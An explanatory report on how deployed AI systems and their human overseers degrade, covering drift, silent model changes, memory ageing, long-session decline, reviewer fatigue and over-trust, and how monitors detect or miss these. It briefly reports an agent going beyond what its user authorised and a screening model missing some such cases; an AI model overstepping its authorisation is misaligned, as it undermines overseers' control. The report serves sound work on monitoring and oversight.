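# Detecting and Removing Degraded AI Systems and Overseers in Long Deployments

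## What does it mean for an AI system or its overseer to be degraded?

An organisation usually tests an artificial intelligence (AI) system before putting it to work, then runs it for months or years. Over that time the system may become worse at its job. So may its overseers, the people whose job is to check, approve, correct or stop its work. Engineers call watching for such declines in a system post-deployment monitoring, and the practice is young. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, reviewed 87 papers and drew on three workshops with more than 250 participants. It found wide agreement that monitoring is necessary but very little on how to do it. Some participants asked whether anyone had established a performance baseline, and wanted agreement on how large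 a deviation should trigger a review.

An AI system or an overseer is degraded when it performs its assigned task worse than it did at approval, or worse than the task now requires. In either case, someone has to write down the standard, because otherwise there is no way to settle whether performance has fallen below it. Suppose a hospital requires a system to sort 92% of referral letters correctly, and approves one that sorts 96% correctly. If the system slips to 94%, it has degraded relative to its approval score but still meets the requirement. If it slips to 90%, it is degraded by both standards.

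Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) express the approval standard mathematically for language models in *When LLMs get significantly worse*. They ask whether an altered version's accuracy, β, is lower than the original model's accuracy, γ. Their baseline includes the hardware and software that run the original model. They report that with enough test questions, even an observed drop of 0.3% can count as a real decline rather than noise. Whether a drop that small matters depends on the task.

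### System, task and standard

A system can fall below its standard because the system changed, because the task changed, or because the standard rose.

A system can change when its supplier swaps in a new model version, compresses the old one to save money, or ships an update with a bug. Its task can change when it has to handle new laws, new products or a new kind of customer. The standard can also rise while the system and the task stay the same. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that when it re-ran its automated code reviewer on a faulty change, the newer Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. Opus 4.6 had not changed, but a company that now expects its reviewer to catch bugs of that kind would still have reason to replace it.

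The distinction affects the remedy. Rollback, a return to an earlier version, can undo a bad update, but it doesn't help when a system is outdated because the law has changed, since the earlier version is at least as out of date.

Changes to the task can also make a model unfit while its weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same. The weights hold facts as they stood when the training data ended, a date known as the training cutoff. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) studies this with questions about who holds a given position. An answer that was right at the cutoff becomes wrong when the position changes hands. A model may name the current holder, a past holder, or somebody who never held the position.

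*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) gives an example from German tenancy law. Until the end of 2024, a tenant who objected to a notice of termination had to do so in writing, with a handwritten signature. Since 1 January 2025, an email is enough. If a model with a cutoff in autumn 2024 tells a tenant to send a signed letter because an email is invalid, it is giving advice that was correct in December 2024 but was wrong by February 2025.

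Prior and colleagues put 115 questions of this kind to ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose training data predate the amendments. From memory, the two models reached the correct outcome on 40% and 24% of the questions. When software looked up the statute in force on the date of the facts and supplied its text, they scored between 83% and 87%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined to answer 22 times, while ChatGPT-5.1 always answered. Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so the 40% probably overstates ChatGPT-5.1's ability, and neither model gave fully correct legal reasoning on any question from memory. Because every question depends on an amended provision, there is no matched score on unchanged law. The results therefore show how much worse the models do without the current text, but not how far their accuracy fell when the law changed.

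Time does not always push scores down. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, gave two fixed OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, test material from successive years. Scores fell with later material on a task of predicting scientific citations, and rose on questions about the news. The same researchers also trained small models, each on web text from a single year, and computed an excess loss:

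ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

Here L(s, t) is the error of a model trained on text from year s when it predicts text from year t. Subtracting L(t, t), the error of a model trained on text from year t, removes the effect of some years being harder to predict than others and leaves the excess loss. Excess loss grew smoothly with the gap between the two years, and it grew faster when the test text came after the training text, as it does in every deployment.

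*Test of Time* (2025), by contrast, reports no decline after the cutoff for eight leading models over 26 months, on questions that a language model generated from scientific papers. Rewording the problems in a coding test that had shown a decline, without changing their solutions, made the decline disappear. One explanation that fits all these results is that models do worse when the correct answer has changed, as it does when a statute is amended, but not when a problem is only reworded. If so, a model's age is weak evidence that it is unfit, and it is better to ask whether anything it relies on has changed.

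### The layers of a deployed system

Users rarely interact with a model directly. They usually use it through a harness, the software that turns the model into a product by adding instructions, tools, memory and default settings. Serving hardware and software (the chips, the compilers and the routing of requests among servers) run the model's weights. Many systems also draw on data sources such as document stores, databases and web search.

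The way a model is served can change its answers, even at its most predictable setting. As Kübler and colleagues explain, the answer to the same question can vary with the hardware, the software framework and even the batch of requests that a server handles together. Computers round numbers as they go, so (a + b) + c does not always equal a + (b + c), and the tiny differences accumulate. These differences are usually harmless, but serving can also introduce real faults. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three that overlapped in August and September 2025, on a service that runs across three makes of chip. One sent requests to servers with the wrong configuration, affecting 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first and 16% in the worst hour. Another inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. The third, a compiler bug, sometimes discarded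 the most probable next word.

The harness can change a model's results a great deal. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scores 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test that uses unfamiliar game-like environments, with the test organiser's standard harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scores 99.9% with a harness that preserves its reasoning between requests. Both runs use the same weights, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes. Commercial developers tune their harnesses to each model's quirks, according to OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, so a harness that suits one model may well make its successor perform worse than it could. Harness changes can also do accidental damage, as they did in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, in March and April 2026.

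The German law study is also a test of data sources. Ordinary web search raised ChatGPT-5.1's score from 40% to only 47%, while a curated and dated collection of statutes raised it to 83%.

A fault in any of these layers can look the same from outside. The tenant's legal assistant could wrongly answer that an email is not enough because the weights predate the amendment, the statute database lacks it, the harness lost the date from the question, or the request went to a misconfigured server.

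Something similar happened with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Users complained in autumn 2025 that it was getting worse, and *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that an investigation found small faults in several places. Some older chips performed slightly worse. Long conversations lost accuracy each time the harness compressed them into a summary. In under 0.25% of sessions, a bug in the step that selects each word made replies switch language mid-sentence. Anthropic's customers had seen stray foreign characters a few weeks earlier because of an unrelated fault.

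### What overseers do

Overseers do four main kinds of work. They approve actions, such as deleting files or sending a payment, before an AI agent takes them. They review outputs after the fact, often only a sample, as when a lawyer checks the citations in a machine-written draft. They decide whether warnings from automatic monitors point to real problems. And they stop the system when necessary, which may include keeping the work going without it.

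An overseer can be good at one of these tasks and poor at another. Approvals and reviews happen daily and leave a record that somebody could check. An emergency stop may happen once a year or never, so an overseer could lose the ability to carry one out and nobody could tell from the record.

The definition of degradation applies to overseers as well as systems. The person may have changed, through fatigue, illness or lack of practice. The task may have changed, because the system now works faster or makes errors that are harder to spot. Or the employer may now expect a reviewer to catch 95% of errors where 80% used to be enough. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that people may be unable to keep up with the speed and complexity of the systems they watch. An overseer who can't keep up is performing worse than the task requires, even if they are as sharp as on the first day, so calling an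 overseer degraded does not imply blame.

### Four mechanisms

Scheduled review is a test or reassessment at set times, whether or not anyone suspects a problem, such as a car's annual roadworthiness inspection. A complaint process lets the people affected report poor performance, as when a passenger phones the bus company about a driver who ran a red light. In peer review, others who do the same kind of work make the assessment, as when two teachers mark the same exam scripts and compare their grades. A fixed limit ends service at a set age, date, duration or amount of use, without judging fitness. A use-by date on milk works this way, so people throw away some milk that is still good.

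All four have counterparts in AI oversight. A company can repeat its approval test every month, put a "thumbs down" button under each answer, have a second model grade the first one's work, or set a date on which a model version retires. It can do much the same with its overseers, including limiting the length of their shifts. The mechanisms differ in where their information comes from. A fixed limit uses no information about performance, so it can only preempt a decline, not detect one.

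### Sensitivity, false alarms and delay

Three quantities describe how well a check works. Sensitivity is the share of degraded systems or overseers that the check flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound ones that it flags. Detection delay is the time between the start of a decline and its discovery. Kübler and colleagues call sensitivity the power of a test and a false alarm a type-I error, and they hold the rate of type-I errors to the usual 5%.

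Suppose an agency has 1,000 AI systems in service, 40 of them degraded, and runs a monthly check with a sensitivity of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The check flags 30 of the degraded systems and misses 10. It also flags 48 of the 960 sound systems. More than six in ten of the 78 flags are therefore false, because sound systems outnumber degraded ones by 24 to 1. The agency could require stronger evidence before raising a flag, but it would then miss more of the degraded systems.

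Suppose one of those systems begins to decline on 10 March and is checked on the first of each month. If the April check detects the decline, the delay is 22 days. If the April check misses it and the May check detects it, the delay is 52 days. The average delay therefore depends on the interval between checks and on how likely each check is to detect the decline.

### Detection, diagnosis and removal

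Ending a decline takes diagnosis and removal as well as detection. Detection means establishing that something has got worse, diagnosis means finding out which part and why, and removal means taking the degraded part or person out of service or substituting a sound one. Each step can fail even if the others work.

In the 2025 incident at Anthropic, the company's own evaluations missed the degradation. Users began reporting it in early August, but their reports looked much like ordinary complaints, and the company opened an investigation only late in the month. Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of a routine load-balancing change, but engineers did not immediately connect the two. They deployed a fix for the misrouted requests on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began, and it took another two weeks to reach every platform. In the meantime, about 30% of Claude Code users had at least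 one message routed to the wrong type of server. Engineers could not reproduce a separate compiler bug on the Sonnet 4 model but rolled back the related change there anyway, which was sensible because an easy rollback need not wait for a diagnosis.

The Codex case went wrong at diagnosis. OpenAI took the complaints seriously even though its top-line product metrics showed no problem, and it freed a team of engineers from other work for a week to investigate. After the week, Tibo reported that they had found no single large cause, but one fault remained. John Zachary Fitch, a Codex user, says that in January 2026 he traced it to a release of 1 October, in which Codex stopped passing certain settings to the programs it launched, making some of them run far more slowly. OpenAI merged a fix the day after he traced it, 100 days after the faulty release.

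Removal can fail because there is no one to carry it out. Participants in workshops described by Rao and colleagues said it was unclear what the plan was after monitoring found an anomaly, and asked who could act on it. One participant thought it was impossible to retract open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. The developer can publish a corrected version, but the old copies keep running until the people running them switch.

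## How do AI systems get worse after deployment?

Many of the faults at Anthropic and OpenAI came from changes the companies made themselves. A system can also get worse when nobody changes it, because its inputs change, the right answers change, or it works from a growing record of its own past. These problems need different remedies, and a restart that fixes one kind of decline won't fix most of the others.

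### Data drift and concept drift

Data drift is a change in the inputs a system receives. Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers. Either could affect the hospital's letter-sorting system.

Suppose that at approval 90% of the referral letters were typed and 10% were scans of handwriting. The system sorted 98% of the typed letters and 78% of the scans correctly, so its overall accuracy was

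0.90 × 98% + 0.10 × 78% = 96%

The hospital then starts taking referrals from a group of clinics where doctors write by hand, and scans rise to 40% of the total:

0.60 × 98% + 0.40 × 78% = 90%

The system handles each kind of letter as well as before, but its overall accuracy has fallen below the 92% the hospital requires. If the new clinics had typed their letters, accuracy would have risen, so data drift is not always harmful.

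For concept drift, suppose that the mix of letters stays the same and the hospital changes its rules. The system marks letters as urgent or routine, and 8% of them describe a symptom that used to be routine and is now urgent. The system marks 96% of those letters as routine, which used to be correct, and 4% as urgent, which used to be a mistake. Under the new rule it is right only on the 4%:

0.92 × 96% + 0.08 × 4% = 88.6%

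A program that counts scans would detect the data drift without needing the correct category for any letter. It would miss the concept drift, because the letters look the same as before. Detecting that requires someone to sort a new batch of letters under the new rule and compare the results with the system's. The amendment to German tenancy law was also concept drift, because tenants kept asking the same question but the correct answer changed.

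### Ageing in predictive models

The often-repeated claim that 91% of AI models get worse with time comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022), a study of models that predict a number from past records. The 32 datasets covered the weather in Basel, waiting times at four outpatient clinics, flight delays at 15 US airports and the closing prices of 11 stocks. The researchers made 128 pairs by matching each dataset with four standard types of model: ridge regression (a form of linear regression), a random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network.

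They then simulated 20,000 deployments. Each simulation trained a model on one year of data ending at a random date t₀ and tested it on data from dT days later. The measure of ageing was a ratio of errors:

E(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)

MSE (mean squared error) is the average squared gap between prediction and outcome. A ratio of 1 means the model is as accurate as when it was new, and a ratio of 2 means its MSE has doubled.

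Vela and colleagues report degradation in 91% of the pairs, but they do not state how far the ratio had to rise, or for how long, before a pair counted. Elsewhere they treat a model as accurate while the ratio stays below 2, but they do not say whether the 91% figure uses that threshold. Doubling the error can be mild or severe, depending on how accurate the model was at first. The models explained between 70% and 90% of the variation in outcomes when new. If that variation stays constant, doubling the error reduces the share a model explains from 90% to 80%, or from 70% to 40%.

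The 91% figure therefore means that error tended to rise with time since training in most combinations of these datasets and model types, not that 91% of deployed AI systems fail or that models lose 91% of their accuracy. Airports and stocks make up 26 of the 32 datasets, so they don't represent the range of ways people use AI, and none of the models is a language model.

Models declined in different ways. Some got worse gradually, but a neural network predicting the weather was accurate for about a year and then broke down abruptly, while ridge regression stayed accurate on the same data. Other models kept a low typical error while their worst errors grew, which an average would hide. Some errors rose and fell on a 365-day cycle, so a model that does badly every winter could pass a test in a good month.

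The comparison by Vela and colleagues shows that the same change in the data can ruin one model and barely affect another, so an alarm that monitors only the data can't show an operator which model has degraded. Their conclusion that ageing is a separate phenomenon from data drift seems too strong. If the inputs and their relation to the right answers were identical on two dates, a fixed model's expected error would be identical too, so some change in the data must have caused the rise in error, even if it is too subtle to see on a chart.

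### Silent version changes

A supplier can replace the model behind a service without telling customers what has changed. In the best-known study of this, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The models are long out of date, but the argument over the results still matters because it was about whether the newer version had lost ability or only behaved differently.

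In the first version of the study, GPT-4 was tested on whether it could tell if each of 500 numbers was prime. Its score fell from 97.6% for the March version to 2.4% for the June version, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. But all 500 numbers were prime. The essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* added 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". This suggests that both versions were guessing, and that the score fell because the usual guess changed.

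Chen and colleagues later revised the test to use 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, about what it would get by always answering "composite". This result probably differs from the critics' because the two tests used different composites. The critics had excluded any number with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from a range in which more than half of all composites are even. The March version could identify those. It also wrote out its working, averaging 638 characters per reply, while the June version averaged four. GPT-4 therefore did get worse on easy numbers, but by far less than the original test suggested.

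The share of GPT-4's answers to programming problems that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, and the marks stopped the code from running. After Chen and colleagues removed them, the score rose from 52% (26 of 50 problems) in March to 70% (35 of 50) in June. When they asked for "yes" or "no" in square brackets, compliance fell from 99.5% to 0.5% because the June version capitalised the first letter.

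A change in output format can make a system unusable. A company whose harness runs the model's code automatically would have seen its success rate drop from 52% to 10%, regardless of the code's quality. The company could fix this by having the harness remove the formatting marks, whereas a loss of ability would require a different model.

Individual answers can also change more than the average score does. GPT-4's score on a US medical licensing exam fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Customers can avoid such changes by staying on a fixed, dated version for as long as the supplier offers it, which in 2023 was a few months. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe still named keeping up with fast releases as a barrier to monitoring.

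### Cheaper serving

A supplier can also keep the same version and run it more cheaply. One common method is quantization, which stores the model's numbers with fewer bits. Using 8 bits instead of 16 saves memory, but each number can then take only 256 different values instead of 65,536, so the model calculates less exactly.

The effect of quantizing a model, or storing and processing its numbers at lower precision, depends on which parts the supplier quantizes. When Kübler and colleagues quantized the attention calculations of Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model, and the cache that holds its intermediate results for the text so far, accuracy fell by 0.79 percentage points. They also cite Kurtic and colleagues, who found one 8-bit format to be effectively lossless for models of every size. Quantization is therefore a reason to test a system again, but not evidence that it has degraded.

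A small drop in average accuracy can hide many changes on individual questions. Kübler and colleagues estimate that an optimised model's result typically flips between right and wrong on about 10% of questions. At that rate, a drop of 0.79 points over 1,000 questions means about 54 new errors and 46 new correct answers. A customer whose work resembles the 54 questions the model newly gets wrong would notice a much larger decline than the average. Rounding noise causes such flips even without quantization, so separating its effects from those of quantization requires a paired test.

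### Harness changes and growing memory

A harness can get worse even without the kind of update that damaged Claude Code. Many harnesses include a memory that carries information between sessions, and this memory changes every time somebody uses the system.

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this called AgingBench. In the main experiments, an agent went through 50 simulated sessions, about 122,000 tokens (word fragments) of conversation, in settings such as research notes, household budgets and software planning. At ten checkpoints between sessions 8 and 50, it answered questions about earlier sessions. The researchers used fixed rules to score the answers against a key, and compared ten memory designs.

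A deployed agent's memory can fail in at least four ways. In compression, a model summarises past sessions and drops a fact that turns out to matter. In interference, the fact is still in memory but the agent retrieves a similar entry instead, so it might give one client's budget as another's. In revision, a fact changes but the agent still gives the old value. In maintenance, an operator's intervention, such as replacing the model that writes the memory, removes facts the agent had kept.

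The table compares three of the designs, whose memories aged very differently. Each cell gives the result with GPT-4o mini first, then with the newer GPT-6 Luna.

| Memory design | Facts missing from memory at session 50 | Accuracy lost to interference (points) | Changed facts answered with an old value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search over the raw record | 0%, 0% | 37, 37 | 57%, 54% |
| Notes that the model manages itself | 76%, 9% | 17, 3 | 50%, 6% |
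| One summary, repeatedly consolidated | 88%, 97% | 16, 17 | 19%, 4% |

The newer model helped greatly when it wrote the notes, but barely helped with search over the raw record, because the search software decides which passages the model sees. The consolidated summary kept up with facts that changed but lost nearly all the facts that stayed the same.

Zhu and colleagues also replaced the model at session 30 and compared each run with one that had no replacement. The search-based memories hardly changed. But when the newer Haiku 5.5 took over a consolidated summary that Claude Haiku 4.5 had maintained, the share of stored facts still present at session 50 was 64 percentage points lower than without the switch. An upgrade that improves a model on ordinary tests can therefore badly damage a memory that the old model had maintained well.

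These failures are hard to see from the replies. When working from the raw record, the agent rarely declined to answer and increasingly gave a value that belonged to someone else, although it may have done so partly because it was told to reply with only a value. When the researchers gave it tasks instead, such as writing an email to "my gym", accuracy fell further, and the agent asked the user for the missing detail in only a minority of its wrong replies.

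To find the faulty stage, Zhu and colleagues reran the questions with parts of the memory replaced by perfect substitutes. Suppose an agent scores 50% normally, 70% when a perfect search fetches whatever its memory holds, and 90% when it receives the original passages. Search then accounts for 20 points of the loss, writing to memory for another 20, and the model's failure to use correct information for the last 10. A better model for reading the memory could therefore recover at most 10 points.

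The sessions are generated conversations, so they leave out users who repeat a forgotten fact or correct a mistake. They also do not test what else might go wrong when a real process runs for days. *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025) gives some support from a different task, a series of social conversations. Every model's replies became less believable as episodes accumulated when its memory was the full record of past episodes, and GPT-4o's declined most steeply. A more advanced memory method improved the scores considerably, and human participants did well throughout.

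### Decline within one long session

Long tasks fail more often than short ones even if the agent doesn't get worse along the way. If an agent gets each step right with probability r, and the steps are independent, it completes a task of H steps with probability rᴴ. An agent that is 99% reliable at every step completes only 37% of 100-step tasks. Showing a decline therefore requires evidence that the agent does worse on later steps than on earlier ones.

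*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) reports that nine mostly older models succeeded less often on longer tasks and became less accurate per step as a run continued. On a task of following a hidden chain with a search tool, DeepSeek-V3 succeeded every time at four steps, 67% of the time at eight and 27% at sixteen. Across the longer runs in the study, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. The tasks are artificial, and the measured results are more useful than the projections, some of which do not follow from the study's stated formula. For example, the study gives 42% success at eight steps for a reliability of 0.61 per step, but 0.61⁸ is about 2%.

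*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) provides better controlled evidence. It tests whether accuracy falls as a conversation grows and whether there are warning signs. A short experiment used 48 school-level maths problems, each split into four to nine pieces that the user revealed one per turn. The model was given either the whole conversation or only the user's messages. Including the model's own replies cut success on the final answer from 90% to 69% for GPT-4o-mini and from 35% to 6% for Mistral-7B. Llama-4 Scout fell from 96% to 85%, but 48 problems are too few to establish that this difference is real. When Mistral-7B was given its own replies, it tended to keep asking for more information when it already had everything it needed.

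The longer experiment used 100-turn dialogues about a budget, warehouse stock, a laboratory protocol or project milestones. Each turn reported new events and asked a question that depended on everything so far, and a program computed the right answer. Şenol set the difficulty for each model in advance and held it constant in some dialogues, so that harder questions could not explain a fall in performance. Each model went through 30 dialogues both with the full transcript and with a verified state summary in its place, which was a short, correct statement of the current situation supplied by the program.

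| Model | Full transcript, turns 1–5 | Turns 6–20 | Turns 21–100 | Verified summary, turns 21–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 61% | 25% | 9% | 65% |
| Llama-3 70B | 60% | 31% | 11% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61% | 31% | 8% | 71% |

In the dialogues that stayed easy to the end, accuracy after turn 20 was 10% to 14% with the transcript and 82% to 86% with the summary.

Suppose warehouse B holds 25 crates of a part and 40 more arrive. A model with the transcript has to find the 25 and add the 40. If it wrongly said 15 at an earlier turn, that figure is still in the transcript and isn't marked as wrong. The summary gives only the current stock, 65 crates.

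The summary shortens the text, removes the model's own replies and supplies the truth, so the experiment shows that the remedy works but not which of these changes is responsible. A summary that the model wrote itself would probably work less well. Shortening alone does not seem to help, since Mittal found that success fell faster when the agent kept only a recent window of history and some carried-over state. All of the models Şenol tested are also well behind the current leaders. Gemma 4 31B, a stronger model, answered even the hardest questions too accurately to be used in the experiment, so newer models may take longer to degrade.

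Operators rarely have the correct answers to check against, so Şenol also tested three signals that don't need them. Consistency is how often repeated attempts at a question agree, coherence is how rarely neighbouring steps of reasoning contradict each other, and stability is how similar the wording of repeated replies is. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, stability rose from 0.94 to 0.98 and coherence fell only slightly, from 0.54 to 0.47. Consistency fell from 0.79 to 0.64, but by then the model had already lost most of its accuracy. These signals can miss errors because a model that starts with the wrong stock figure can reason from it coherently and give the same wrong answer every time.

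Standard drift detectors did no better. Şenol tuned five of them to raise false alarms in at most 5% of the dialogues with constant difficulty. A signal counted as an early warning only if it raised an alarm before a detector with direct access to the accuracy did, stayed within the false-alarm limit, and did both in more than one model. No signal met all three criteria. With the full transcript, the decline began at the first turn, so there was no earlier period to compare against.

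The verified summary removed that early collapse and left only the planned increases in difficulty. For Llama-3 and Gemma 3, a rule based on coherence flagged 27 of the 36 dialogues whose difficulty changed, but also 9 of the 24 whose difficulty did not. The monitor was partly at fault because it could not raise an alarm before turn 40, and some of the changes happened earlier. A revised detector without that limit caught only 18 of 54 changes using coherence, usually later than the detector with access to accuracy.

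Even a detector that knows whether each answer is right has little to go on in a single conversation. If it averages the last W answers from each of m conversations, the smallest drop in accuracy that it can reliably detect is

δ = (z₁₋α σ₀ + zβ σ₁) / √(mW)

Here σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single answer's score before and after the drop, and the z values depend on the false-alarm rate α and the sensitivity β. With a starting accuracy of 80%, a window of 20 answers, a false-alarm rate of 5% and a sensitivity of 80%, the smallest detectable drop is about 24 points in one conversation, 10 points across six and 5 points across eighteen. Checking at every turn raises all three figures, because each extra check is another chance of a false alarm. An operator will usually learn more from pooling many conversations than from watching one closely.

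### What a restart, a rollback or retraining can cure

| Cause | Does a restart help? | What restores performance |
|---|---|---|
| Changed inputs | No | Retraining on the new inputs, or converting them to the old form |
| Changed right answers | No | Retraining on fresh answers, or supplying current facts with each request |
| New model version | No | Rollback while the old version is available, or an adapted harness |
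| Cheaper serving | No | A return to higher precision |
| Harness change | No | Rollback of the change |
| Memory that persists across sessions | No | Repairing the memory or restoring an earlier copy |
| One long session | Yes | A new session that starts from a correct statement of the task |

Most of these declines can be reversed. The exceptions occur when the supplier has withdrawn a model version or when facts have been deleted from memory without a backup. For example, going back to Haiku 4.5 would not restore what Haiku 5.5 had already dropped from the summary. Seasonal errors may go away without repair and return a year later.

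A restart takes little effort, which is one argument for session limits, but it loses whatever correct information the session had built up unless somebody carries it over. Retraining takes far more. Vela and colleagues point out that it requires a reliable signal of when to retrain and a steady supply of recent correct answers, and that the new model may lose abilities the old one had. They say many high-risk industries, including healthcare, avoid automatic retraining for such reasons. A retrained model is also a new version, so it needs to pass the approval test again before it replaces the old one.

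## How do the people who oversee AI get worse at it?

A company can usually return to an earlier version of a model, but it can't do that with a person. The remedy for an overseer's decline depends on the cause. Attention may fade during a long watch. The overseer may come to trust a machine that is usually right and check it less. Skills may weaken because the machine now does the work that kept them in practice. Age or illness may also permanently reduce what the person can do.

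| Cause | Rough time scale | Does rest reverse it? | Does practice reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fading attention (vigilance decrement) | Minutes to hours | Yes | No |
| Over-trust (automation complacency) | Days to months of correct results | No | Perhaps, if it includes the machine's mistakes |
| Loss of unaided skill (deskilling) | Months to years | No | Probably, if the machine is off |
| Age or lasting illness | Usually years | No | No, though treatment sometimes helps |

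These causes can reinforce one another. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes what may happen when AI agents work faster than people can review. Reviewers begin to trust the output too much, then grow tired of constant approval requests and approve them by reflex, and eventually lose the knowledge they need to judge the output. The sequence is plausible, but it comes from an analytical framework without new data. If it is right, time off would help a reviewer early in the sequence but do little for one who has already lost that knowledge.

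### Fading attention

People detect a smaller share of rare signals the longer they keep watch, an effect called the vigilance decrement. In a typical case, a radar operator must pay constant attention to a screen on which almost nothing happens, so the operator's attention drifts. Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, that vigilance also declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads.

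Much AI oversight resembles this. If a reviewer approves or blocks 400 agent actions a day, and one in 2,000 is dangerous, the reviewer will see a dangerous action about once every five working days, and it may come at the end of a long shift.

The reviewer could start missing more of them for two reasons: they have become worse at telling dangerous actions from safe ones, or they have become less willing to raise an alarm. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates these with a measure of discrimination:

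d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of dangerous actions the reviewer blocks, F is the share of safe actions they block, and z converts each share to a position on the normal curve. Suppose that in the first half hour the reviewer blocks 80% of dangerous actions and 5% of safe ones, so d′ is about 2.5. If they later block 60% and 5%, d′ has fallen to 1.9, and they have become worse at telling dangerous actions from safe ones. If they later block 60% and 1.3%, d′ is still about 2.5, so they can tell the difference as well as before but need stronger evidence before they block an action.

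A break should help a reviewer who has become worse at telling safe actions from dangerous ones because they are tired. It may help less if the reviewer has stopped expecting danger, since the next shift will be just as uneventful. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes moving people between tasks, or between versions of a task with and without AI, to limit both fatigue and long exposure to the agent.

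Approving an agent's requests differs from watching radar because a request usually waits until somebody answers it, while a blip disappears. A tired reviewer can therefore at least slow down. Watching an agent work and having to interrupt it in time is more like watching radar.

### Over-trust

Automation complacency means checking a machine less because it has usually been right. Automation bias, a related error, means deferring to the machine's advice even when it is wrong. A complacent radiologist doesn't look closely at the scan, while one with automation bias may see something suspicious and still accept the software's result that the scan is clear.

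Reviewers can become complacent without being lazy. If each check takes 30 seconds and one action in 2,000 is dangerous, a reviewer sees a dangerous action, on average, once in nearly 17 hours of checking. Skipping a check saves time and almost never causes visible harm. If a better model cuts the rate to one in 20,000, the average interval rises to about 167 hours, so an improvement in the system can make its overseer less attentive.

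Anthropic has observed something like this in Claude Code, which for a long time asked users to approve commands and file changes by default. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve, and reports that users accept 93% of the prompts. That figure alone doesn't show that users have stopped reading, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all requests if nearly all were harmless.

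A better test is to show people a request they should refuse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports such an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Willison, a software developer, writes on his blog that the experimenters replaced one permission prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 13.6% of the testers refused. Auto mode, in which a separate model screens the agent's actions, would have blocked 89% of the commands.

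Testers caught even less in longer sessions. Their attention may have faded, or they may just as likely have grown more trusting after a run of harmless prompts. These explanations are hard to separate because both changes would happen over the same period.

There are reasons to discount the 13.6%. Anthropic ran the experiment on its own product and published the result while making auto mode the default. The testers were paid participants, who may have cared less about damage than developers working on their own projects. But even if real developers caught three times as many of the dangerous commands, or about 41%, they would still approve most of them.

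The comparison is with people who click through prompts, not with people who review carefully. In its earlier account of auto mode, Anthropic reported that the screening model missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. It warned against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes infrastructure.

Knowing about the problem does not seem to be enough to prevent it. Sánchez reviews a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy were still misled by a model's wrong advice. In other experiments, readers of medical images became much less accurate when the AI made an incorrect suggestion or missed a cancer.

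People can also trust a machine too little. In one trial in the same review, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases and physicians without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians with access must have ignored much correct advice or failed to elicit it. Telling overseers to be more sceptical could therefore make some of them worse.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people supervising AI agents, found that visible failures could prompt participants to pay attention again, but the effect did not always last.

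### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is a large-scale study of how users' supervision of Claude Code changes with experience. It covers late 2025 and early 2026, when the default was still to approve each action by hand, but users could choose to approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure had passed 40%.

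Users can also interrupt Claude during a turn, which is the stretch of work between when it starts and when it stops. People with around 10 sessions interrupted about 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

One reading is that users become complacent with experience. They more than double their use of automatic approval but interrupt only about four more times per hundred turns. The Decoder takes roughly this view. Many of the interruptions also aren't corrections. When Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 of them by cause, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

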